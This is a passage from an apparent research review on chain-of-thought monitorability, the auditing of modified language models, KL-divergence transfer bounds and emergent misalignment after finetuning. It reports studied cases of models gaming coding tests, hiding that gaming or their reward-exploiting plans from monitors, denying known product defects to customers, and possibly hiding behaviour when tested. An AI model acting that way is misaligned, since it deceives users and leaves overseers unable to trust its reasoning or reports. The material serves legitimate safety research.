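The second column is the same for all three models, so the divergence is zero throughout. In what Anwar and colleagues call revelation, the model behaves as before but its reasoning now exposes the behaviour. In replacement, both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Either can make the reasoning more informative, and the objective does not inherently favour one over the other. Which one happens depends on which pairs of reasoning and output the starting model already supports, and how easily training can reach them.

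Anwar and colleagues considered limiting the overall distribution of outputs instead. That would be hard to compute because it requires averaging over every reasoning text the model might write. It would also permit a private code, since the model could change what individual texts mean as long as the changes cancelled out. The drawback of the constraint they chose is that monitorability training can satisfy it and still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

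### What happened to the test-gaming

In the coding and customer-support experiments, the starting models already misbehaved and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Anwar and colleagues tested the coding model, which had 7 billion parameters, on 192 new problems, with some tests visible and others held back. They counted a program as gaming the tests if it passed the visible ones but failed the full set. They also trained a control model that earned a reward for each token of reasoning, to test whether longer reasoning alone would have been enough.

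| | Before | After (5 runs) | Length control (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that game the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Gaming that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Average reasoning length (tokens) | 53 | 237 | 233 |

Undetected gaming fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. About 59 points of that 68-point drop came from the model gaming the tests less often, and the rest came from the monitor catching more of the gaming that remained. The share of programs that failed even the visible tests rose from 2.5% to about 25%, so some of the gaming was replaced by open failure.

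To identify how the behaviour changed, Anwar and colleagues also had each model write programs from the other's reasoning. The starting model solved 12.0% of problems using its own reasoning and 47.6% using the trained model's. The trained model solved 48.2% using its own. Training had therefore barely changed what the model did with a given text. The change was a case of replacement, because the model had learned to write texts that already led to correct programs.

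The gaming that remained after training was easier to detect, and this wasn't only because the model had given up the kinds that are hard to detect. Its chain of thought also revealed the same kind of gaming more often. When Anwar and colleagues looked only at problems on which both models gamed the tests, the detection rate was 37.8%. For programs that checked for a particular test input, by far the starting model's most common trick, the rate rose from 1.4% before training to 42.4% after, though the monitor still missed more than half of them.

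Both changes occurred on one problem, which was to convert degrees to radians. The visible tests used 90 and 60 degrees. The starting model gave the general formula in its reasoning, then wrote a program that only returned stored answers for those two angles. After one training run, the model wrote much the same program but stated in its reasoning that it was only handling these two cases, and the monitor flagged it. After a separate run from the same starting model, the model wrote a program that worked for every angle tested.

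### Denied defects and unsafe answers

In the customer-support experiment, a model with access to a company's internal records answered customers who asked about product defects. The records confirmed the defect in 107 of the 200 test scenarios. In those scenarios, flat denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of answers, disclosure rose from 17.3% to 74.6%, and refusals and evasive replies almost disappeared. The share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 9.4% to 0.8%.

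Revelation contributed much more here than in the coding experiment. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of answers about real defects to about 2%. If the monitor had still caught only 39.5% of denials, they would have fallen only to about 15%. In scenarios where the model lied at least once both before and after training, detection rose from 38.6% to 92.6%.

The fall in lying is less certain than the rise in openness. Denials reached a low of 14.1% after 500 training steps but rose to 24.5% by step 700, and the two runs differed widely. Detection improved throughout. A developer who stopped training at a different step would therefore have had a model that lied at a different rate, even with the same objective.

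Replacement also occurred in a model with no special history of concealment. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0%, although the training objective did not reward safety. One monitor predicted from part of the reasoning whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. On another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the same monitor improved from 64.5% to 69.8%, while the rate of unsafe answers changed little, from 21.9% to 22.8%. That looks more like revelation, though answers to individual requests could have changed even with similar totals.

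### What carries over between the two models

A developer could train a copy of its model for monitorability, have auditors study the copy, and deploy the original. With the coding model, the auditors would find that the copy games the tests about a quarter of the time, while users would get the original, which does so 86% of the time. The copy's reasoning would also mislead the auditors. When the copy works honestly towards a solution, its reasoning explains why its program is correct, but the original seldom reasons this way. If training had completely replaced a behaviour, the auditors would find no trace of it in the copy's reasoning or outputs.

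Findings of misbehaviour in the retrained copy transfer to the original better than findings of good behaviour, because auditors can check them on the original. If they run both models on every prompt, they can also see where the behaviour matches. The copy's chain of thought can reveal something about the original only in those cases, and even then the motive it gives may not be the original's.

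If auditors instead study the original coding model and the developer deploys the trained version, the audit would exaggerate the gaming and miss the new tendency to fail the visible tests. The detection and false-alarm rates measured for the monitor would also be out of date. In these experiments the old audit would mostly have been too pessimistic, but unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench rose slightly, so the training can also make some behaviour less safe.

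Both problems disappear if the developer deploys the trained model and repeats the audit on it. Replacement is then an improvement in behaviour. The developer should still keep the original model, because investigators may later need to know what it did and why.

### What the training costs

The loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax did not appear here. After training at the looser limit, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 49.6% instead of 50.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 79.0% instead of 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. On 60 competition mathematics problems, it scored 80.8% instead of 77.9%. These differences are small and could be noise.

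Monitorability training made reasoning more than four times as long in the coding experiment, left its length about the same in customer support and made it about a tenth shorter on HarmBench. Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a model could keep its reasoning short. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which lowered its reasoning's score for completeness and clarity, as rated by a language model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Monitorability training then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens.

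Without the limit on divergence, the side effects were much worse. The coding model gamed the tests in only 10.7% of programs, but just 20.7% of programs were correct, and false alarms rose to 20.1%. The model trained from the shortened GPT-OSS-120B without the limit answered 27.4% of the science questions correctly, compared with 46.6% with the limit, and its reasoning was nearly four times as long.

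It is less clear that the reasoning became more faithful. In the coding and customer-support experiments, cutting the reasoning short changed the outcome more after training than before, so the reasoning seems to have influenced the answer more. On the safety benchmarks, Anwar and colleagues found no such increase, but they did find fewer passages in which the model planned to comply with a harmful request and then didn't. Such passages mislead a monitor, so removing them makes monitoring easier whether or not the reasoning influences the answer.

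### Other ways to train for monitorability

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a method that comes closer to pure revelation. They start from a model that has learned to exploit a faulty reward, such as one given for exceeding a stated word limit. A language model compares outputs with high and low rewards and proposes descriptions of what earns a high reward. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn the reward. They then restart the training, adding this description to the prompt for half of the samples, and train the model to produce the resulting text without seeing the description.

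Across three models and three tasks, the monitor flagged 18% of the exploits after ordinary training and 85% after this method. The average rate of exploitation fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of the drop came from one model on the word-limit task. An auditor can therefore learn more about the ordinarily trained model from this method than from one that removes the behaviour. But the monitor also raised more false alarms, including on models that Yan and Hewitt had trained with a correct reward. A developer who used the method on every model would also have to investigate models that had not learned to exploit.

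Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models on pairs of prompts that differ by one addition, such as a suggested answer or pressure to underperform. They tried three methods: imitating examples that explain the role of the addition, reinforcement learning with scores from a judge, and feedback from a copy of the model with extra guidance. All three generally made the reasoning easier to monitor, but Fu and colleagues show that the usual measure can exaggerate the improvement.

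The difficulty is that a model may give the suggested answer without having been influenced by the suggestion. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that match the suggestion when it is present, $p_0$ the share when it is absent, and $t$ the share of matching answers that the monitor flags when it is present. With $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$, the monitor's detection rate $r_c$ on answers that the suggestion really caused lies between two bounds:

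$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{t+R-1}{R}\Big)\ \le\ r_c\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \frac{t}{R}\Big)$$

If 50% of answers match the suggested answer when the prompt includes the suggestion and 20% match when it doesn't, $R$ is 0.6. A monitor that flags half of the matching answers could then be detecting between 17% and 83% of the real cases. The usual measure is the upper bound. In one test, training raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22, so the monitor may not have improved.

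Hase and Potts introduced counterfactual simulation training in 2026. As Yan and Hewitt describe it, the method alters the input and trains the model on reasoning that lets a monitor predict the model's answer to the altered version. The reasoning has to include more than it does under Anwar and colleagues' method. A monitor predicting the answer for a second patient needs to know which facts about the first one mattered, while a monitor predicting the present output may need only a statement of the plan. But according to Fu and colleagues, Hase and Potts trained and tested only on questions with two options. Yan and Hewitt add that the method assumes some prior knowledge of the misbehaviour, an assumption Anwar and colleagues avoid. Fu and colleagues, however, object that training on mutual information can reward the model for information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for.

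### Shorter reasoning and faulty rewards

Developers also change the reasoning unintentionally, most obviously when they train a model to use fewer tokens. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied three such methods to three open models. Monitors could still detect flattery of the user when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. They were less reliable at detecting misleading hints in medical questions, but mainly under the heaviest compression. For one model, a score that combines detection and false alarms fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

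Faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15 settings. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it by how much a model's reasoning helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. Much of the fall came from models becoming less consistent. Before training, one model based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on the patient's glucose level. Afterward, it still gave glucose as the main factor, but its predictions no longer followed glucose reliably, and its faithfulness score on this task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. These results support Li and colleagues' position better than their own case studies do, because the same training reduced faithfulness but left monitorability largely intact.

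Faulty rewards did more damage in Yan and Hewitt's experiments. Although the reward depended only on the output and no monitor took part in the training, models learned to write up to three times the permitted number of words while reasoning mostly about staying within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped little when the reasoning didn't contain the relevant information.

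### Whether to train the reasoning at all

OpenAI aims to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and Anwar and colleagues attribute a similar practice to Anthropic. The main argument for this policy comes from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which penalising a model for planning to exploit its reward led it to hide the plan and carry on exploiting the reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who include researchers from several leading laboratories, warn more generally in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitorability may be fragile, and they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

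Anwar and colleagues reply that developers should train for monitorability as they already train for good behaviour. Their method includes no monitor, so it doesn't show the model what to evade. They present it as an addition to the existing policy, done as a separate stage after other training. They also tested whether a model could follow instructions to restrict its reasoning, and the training made no meaningful difference after they adjusted for length.

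Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't keep it monitorable, which strengthens the case for training it to reveal more. Yan and Hewitt's models became hard to monitor even with no direct pressure on their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI considers these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor. In the tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also found that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

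The policy still protects evidence that Anwar and colleagues' method gives up. If nobody has trained the reasoning to look informative, an incriminating or reassuring passage is some evidence of what the model is doing. Once training has rewarded informative reasoning, a reassuring passage may be there because it earned a reward. Excluding the monitor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The reward also covers only the present output, so a model gets no reward for revealing an intention to misbehave later.

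The strength of this objection depends on whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested this and say that further work is needed. A developer could run both tests on a copy before changing the model it plans to release, using hidden behaviours that played no part in the monitorability training.

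## How much drift a safety conclusion can survive

Training a model to be easier to monitor can replace its behaviour as well as reveal it, and finetuning for other purposes can change it too. When an auditor studies a modified model and the developer deploys the original, the audit's conclusions hold for the original only if the two models are close enough. A mathematical guarantee exists for models that are extremely close, but most of the modifications described so far probably move a model too far for that guarantee to help. Auditors therefore have to compare the two models directly on the behaviour they care about, and ruling out rare failures takes very many tests.

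### Equal loss, different behaviour

Developers often report the rise in cross-entropy loss as the cost of making a model easier to explain. But as with the question about the deleted file, two models can have the same loss and behave differently, even when the loss is an average over many replies. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are equally common replies to a certain request in the test text. The original model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, and the modified model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of −½ ln 0.6 − ½ ln 0.4, or about 0.71 nats. The KL divergence between them is

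$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.081\text{ nats}$$

If the model should refuse this request, the original agrees to it one and a half times as often as the modified model does.

The small loss gaps after finetuning a model around a dictionary don't show that the finetuned model is close to the original, because the loss is measured on text that people wrote, where better predictions in one place can cancel out worse ones in another. On text sampled from the original model, the rise in loss equals the KL divergence between the two models.

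### The transfer bound

An auditor wants to know how much more often the deployed model could do something bad than the model in the audit. Let $B$ be the set of outputs that count as bad, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the output distributions of the original and modified models. The total variation distance between them is

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|$$

This is the largest difference between $P(B)$ and $Q(B)$ over all sets of outputs $B$. It reaches this maximum when $B$ contains exactly the outputs that $P$ makes more likely than $Q$ does. Since both distributions add up to 1, $P$'s surplus on those outputs equals its deficit on all the others, so each is half of the total difference. In the 60/40 example, the distance is 0.2.

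Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to KL divergence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Sort all outputs into two groups, bad and not bad, and write $p=P(B)$ and $q=Q(B)$. Merging outputs into groups can only lower the KL divergence, so

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Call the right-hand side $kl(p\|q)$. It is never smaller than $2(p-q)^2$. To see why, hold $p$ fixed and let $g(q)=kl(p\|q)-2(p-q)^2$. This is zero at $q=p$, and its slope is

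$$g'(q)=(q-p)\Big(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\Big)$$

Because $q(1-q)$ never exceeds ¼, the second factor is never negative. So $g$ falls until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards, which means that it never drops below zero. This holds for every possible $B$, including the one with the largest difference, so

$$|P(B)-Q(B)|\ \le\ TV(P,Q)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

In the 60/40 example, the right-hand side is 0.201, barely more than the actual difference of 0.2.

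The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers that the original model writes. If the average per token is $d$ and the answer has $T$ tokens, the rate of any bad event can differ between the two models by at most $\sqrt{Td/2}$. The table shows this bound for an answer of 500 tokens.

| KL per token (nats) | KL for the answer (nats) | Largest possible difference in a bad event's rate |
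|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 16 percentage points |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 5 percentage points |

In the top row, the formula gives a bound of 158 percentage points, which excludes nothing because a probability can't change by more than 100. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound stops being useful after 200 tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives a bound that adds up the total variation distances of the individual tokens. This bound is looser if the auditor knows only the KL divergence. In the bottom row, each token's distance could be as large as 0.0022, so the bound for 500 tokens exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

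### Conditions on the bound

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies the same bound to the rate of harmful answers, first for a single prompt and then averaged over a set of prompts. The averaged version limits only the change in the average rate. Suppose the answers to 1,000 prompts have an average KL divergence of 0.005 nats, as in the bottom row of the table. If one prompt accounts for all of it, that prompt has a divergence of 5 nats, and the model could go from always refusing it to always complying. The auditor therefore has to measure KL divergence on prompts that matter for safety, using answers sampled from the original model. A low value on web pages during training doesn't show that the divergence on those prompts is low.

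The bound also assumes that the deployed system samples from the same probabilities that the auditor compared. Suppose the original model gives "Yes" 50.1% and "No" 49.9%, and the modified model does the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.000008 nats. But if the system always picks the most likely token, the modification changes its answer from "Yes" to "No" every time.

Auditors need a far smaller divergence to put a useful limit on rare failures. Suppose the modified model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. If the two models' rates can differ by five percentage points, the original could give harmful answers about 5% of the time. $kl(p\|q)$ gives a tighter limit when one of the rates is close to zero. With a divergence of 0.005 nats for the whole answer, it limits the original's rate to about 0.23%, which is still 23 times the modified model's rate. To show that the original's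 rate is at most double, the auditor would need a divergence of about 0.00004 nats for the whole answer, or 0.00000008 nats per token.

Such small values are hard to compute reliably. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard function for this calculation in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The function was least reliable for the compressed models closest to their originals, and it sometimes returned negative values, even though a true KL divergence can't be negative. To certify a tiny divergence, an auditor has to compute it at higher numerical precision than models normally use.

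### What a failed bound means

A failed bound doesn't show that the model's behaviour has drifted. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the whole difference between the models makes bad outputs more likely, but usually most of the difference affects other outputs. If the modified model tends to write "cannot" where the original writes "can't", the KL divergence may be large even though both models refuse the same requests.

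Models often keep their abilities at divergences where the bound is useless. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to models and tested their reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and retrieval. Accuracy stayed at its original level while the KL divergence was below 0.01 nats. This is evidence that small random changes do little harm on average, but it doesn't show that a rare or hidden behaviour stayed the same.

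The bound also covers only behaviour. A conclusion about mechanism needs evidence from inside both models, however small the KL divergence is.

### Changes that cancel out

An unchanged refusal rate can hide changes in behavior, just as an unchanged loss can. Suppose an auditor gives the original and modified models the same 1,000 borderline requests, and each model refuses 500. The modified model might refuse 30 requests that the original answered and answer 30 that the original refused, so 60 decisions, or 6%, would change while the refusal rate stayed the same. If the newly answered requests are about weapons and the newly refused ones are about medicine doses, the modified model is both more dangerous and less useful.

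*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in models compressed by storing numbers at lower precision. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised that figure.

When Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama-2-70B to four bits, it changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The models they tested were less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changed those more easily. Enough of the changed wrong answers became right to roughly balance the right answers lost. The compressed models with many flips also did significantly worse in open-ended conversation, according to a GPT-4 judge, although their benchmark accuracy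 had barely changed.

More recent measurements relate flips to KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals. Both versions read the same text, and Felicio counted how often their most likely next token differed. This flip rate was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. It also grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence:

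$$\text{flip rate}\approx\kappa\sqrt{D_{KL}},\qquad 0.13\le\kappa\le 0.565$$

The factor $\kappa$ depends on the model and the text. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the most likely token changes at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions, or about 7 to 28 tokens in a 500-token answer. An auditor therefore can't determine from KL divergence alone how many choices have changed, and Felicio recommends reporting total variation distance when comparing results across texts.

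Neither KL divergence nor flip rate shows how much the changes matter. Felicio compressed Gemma-3-4B by two methods that gave the same KL divergence, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8. Felicio also warns that the link between KL divergence and flip rate may not hold after finetuning, because it relies on changes that act like random noise. Finetuning pushes a model in a particular direction, so its effects may concentrate in one kind of behaviour.

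Some apparent flips come from random sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer per prompt matched the model's usual decision to refuse or comply only 92.5% of the time. With three answers per prompt, agreement rose to 95%. An auditor should therefore run the original model twice and count how often its decision changes. Only flips beyond that number are evidence that the modification changed something.

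### Ruling out rare failures

If a model fails with probability $r$ on each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-r)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $r$, an auditor needs enough clean trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{r}$$

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 29,956 trials without a failure. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that common safety benchmarks are far too small for this. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a perfect result shows only that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 such prompts would get a perfect result 95% of the time.

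Testing the deployed model takes far fewer trials than testing a modified one and relying on the transfer bound. If an auditor runs 30,000 clean trials on the modified model and shows that the KL divergence is 0.005 nats per answer, the deployed model could still fail in 0.23% of its answers, as calculated above. About 1,300 clean trials on the deployed model would establish the same limit without measuring divergence.

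These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variants of the same request. If each request has 25 variants and their results have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the effective number of trials by 3.4, so 30,000 prompts count as about 8,800. The correction is approximate, but related prompts always make a clean result less informative. A clean result also can't be extended to prompts unlike those in the test without separate evidence that the model treats them alike.

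Comparing two models' failure rates takes more trials than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. An auditor can set a limit of 1% with 299 trials without a failure, but Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

A targeted search can provide evidence faster than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives an illustrative calculation for an expert search that finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the search finds no harm, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would be for telling a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The auditor has to know how often the search succeeds to use this argument. Testing the search on copies of the model with planted misbehaviour can give an estimate, but the search would be less reliable than estimated if the model recognised the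 test and hid its behaviour.

### Finetuning can weaken safety training

Unlike compression, finetuning teaches a model something, and it can change the model's behaviour more systematically, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers. Both models had become less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training to be helpful may conflict with training to refuse.

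Later work supports the finding but suggests that ordinary data usually has a modest effect. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk depends both on which behaviour the training changes and on whether the data looks harmful.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't disclose, and the model began to give hostile or dangerous answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing in one narrow domain can also cause it.

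In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. They compared a copy of each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the loss of safety that any finetuning can cause. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

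In most cases, the misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training earlier, which kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. This suggests that a developer who makes a model easier to explain should save copies during training and test each one, not just the final version.

The rate also depends on the training data. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code and 25.3% of the time after training on subtly bad legal advice. Seemingly minor features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once,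 much of the effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers corrected for this difference, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### When safety tests miss the change

Standard tests can miss emergent misalignment even when it is common in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the coding data. With that instruction, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture.

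Some models trained on insecure code passed the standard tests after further finetuning on 10,000 harmless conversations, but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues related to code. An auditor should therefore include safety prompts that resemble the text used to modify the model. If that text was mostly Python, for instance, the auditor should also present harmful requests as comments in a program.

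*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and that a low overall rate could hide a large shift in one behaviour. A loss of ability can look like a change in values. For example, a model might give dangerous medical advice because it has forgotten some medicine. Comparing the modified model with one finetuned on similar but harmless data helps distinguish the two.

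### Whether staying close in KL protects behaviour

If small KL divergences made safety conclusions transferable in practice, a developer could limit the divergence during finetuning. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{KL}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta_0$ is the original, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 0.1. They calculated the divergence only on the finetuning data, then tested the model on general questions and on questions about the subject it was trained on. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

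| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by about 90%, even though the training data contained no such questions. This is encouraging for methods that keep a modified model's outputs close to the original's. But after training on legal advice with the penalty, the model's rate of misaligned answers was still 28 times the 0.08% measured before finetuning. Part of the protection also came from the model learning less of the bad behaviour in the training data. When Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach it arithmetic with the meanings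 of the operators swapped, the penalty prevented it from learning the new rules. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, so the penalty doesn't block every unfamiliar task.

They describe the defence as fragile because, in earlier work, misalignment spread after only a little training without the penalty. A stronger penalty isn't always better. The method in *Shape it Up!* uses a KL term to discourage a model from learning unsafe parts of its training examples. Raising the weight of that term from 0.5 to 2 lowered the safety score on one benchmark from 85% to 71%. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a penalty that fades during training, and treats its timing and strength as a trade-off between learning the task and suppressing unintended traits.

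Keeping the model's activations close to the original's was much less effective. Kaczér and colleagues penalised differences in activations at every fifth layer, and the model trained on bad legal advice still gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of general questions. So an auditor can't infer from a small average change in activations that the model behaves safely.

### What this means for interpretability

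None of these experiments finetuned a model to make it easier to explain, so they provide only indirect evidence about methods that do. The weakening of refusals after harmless finetuning is probably a better guide than emergent misalignment, which usually follows training on bad behaviour, because interpretability methods don't need such data. The weakened refusals suggest that a developer should expect a modest loss of safety rather than a hostile model, but should test for both.

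The risk also depends on the training objective. Adapting a model to a dictionary trains it to match the original model's outputs, which should help preserve its behaviour, at least with the dictionary in place. The methods for thinning out attention and removing LayerNorm instead train the model for low loss on text. If a developer applied them to a chat model using mostly web pages, little in the training would encourage the model to keep refusing harmful requests. The published experiments used base models, so they didn't test whether refusals would survive. The monitorability experiments included direct safety tests and found replacement, so a well-intentioned modification can still change a model's behaviour.

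A developer could reduce the risk by including conversations with refusals in the training text and penalising the changed model for diverging from the original model on them. The safety tests would then have to use different requests, because good results on the training conversations might not carry over to others.

### A test protocol

An auditor who wants to apply a finding from a modified model to the deployed one could proceed as follows.

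1. **Fix the threshold.** Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down the conclusion to transfer, the harm categories, the number of trials and the largest acceptable difference. One rule might be that the deployed model may comply with harmful requests at most one percentage point more often, and never in the most serious category. Kaur recommends setting the standard of evidence by weighing the costs. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the auditor begins with even odds that the model is unsafe, a clean result should shift the odds by a factor of 100. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from half that rate, this takes 915 clean trials. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.
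2. **Prepare controls.** The auditor runs the original model twice to measure random variation. The developer also finetunes a copy on the same text for the same number of steps, without the part of the objective that makes it easier to explain, as in the LayerNorm experiments. Copies with planted misbehaviour show whether the tests can detect what they are looking for.
3. **Run safety tests on both versions with paired prompts.** Both models receive the same prompts, with several answers to each. The prompts should include ordinary use, harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals and text that resembles the training data. The auditor counts changes in each direction, separately for each category, and reads the newly answered harmful requests.
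4. **Measure the distance between outputs.** KL divergence and total variation distance on the safety prompts show where the models differ most, including on prompts where neither has yet given a bad answer. The auditor can then draw more samples for those prompts.
5. **Compare internals.** If the conclusion is about mechanism, the auditor repeats the key intervention in both models, as when checking a stand-in. The auditor can also compare how the modification shifted activations on the training text and on the safety prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow finetuning shifted activations in similar ways on its training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. A similar overlap here would be a reason to test more widely.

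Pairing the two models' responses to each request makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the deployed model refuses 47% of 1,000 requests and the modified model refuses 50%. An auditor who ignored the pairing would conclude that the difference could be noise. But suppose the deployed model answers 45 requests that the modified model refuses, and refuses 15 that the modified model answers. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in 1,000.

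If 1,000 prompts produce an even split of 30 and 30, the true refusal rates could still differ by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence. Narrowing this margin to one point would take about 2,300 prompts. If the result doesn't meet the threshold, the auditor should repeat the relevant part of the audit on the deployed model instead of relaxing the threshold.

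## Reading a model without changing it

Auditors can leave the model unchanged and attach a reader, a tool that takes the model's activations and describes what they contain. The audited model is then the one users get, so there is no drift to measure. But a reader can miss part of an activation or describe something that isn't there, so auditors still have to show that its descriptions are faithful.

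### Keeping the error term

A dictionary can serve as a reader if the auditor adds the error term $\varepsilon$ back to the reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$x=\hat x+\varepsilon$$

The later layers still receive the activation $x$, so the output can't change.

Suppose a user asks a legal question, the activation is (4, 3) and the dictionary's offset is zero. A later layer computes a refusal score by adding half of the first number to the second.

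| Part of the activation | Vector | Added to the refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature "legal language" | (4, 0) | 2 |
| Feature "question" | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Error term | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 5 |

The error term contributes 2 of the score's 5 points, so leaving it out would lower the score to 3. Including it gives the right score but leaves 40% of that score without a label, even though the error term accounts for only 16% of the activation's squared length (4 out of 25).

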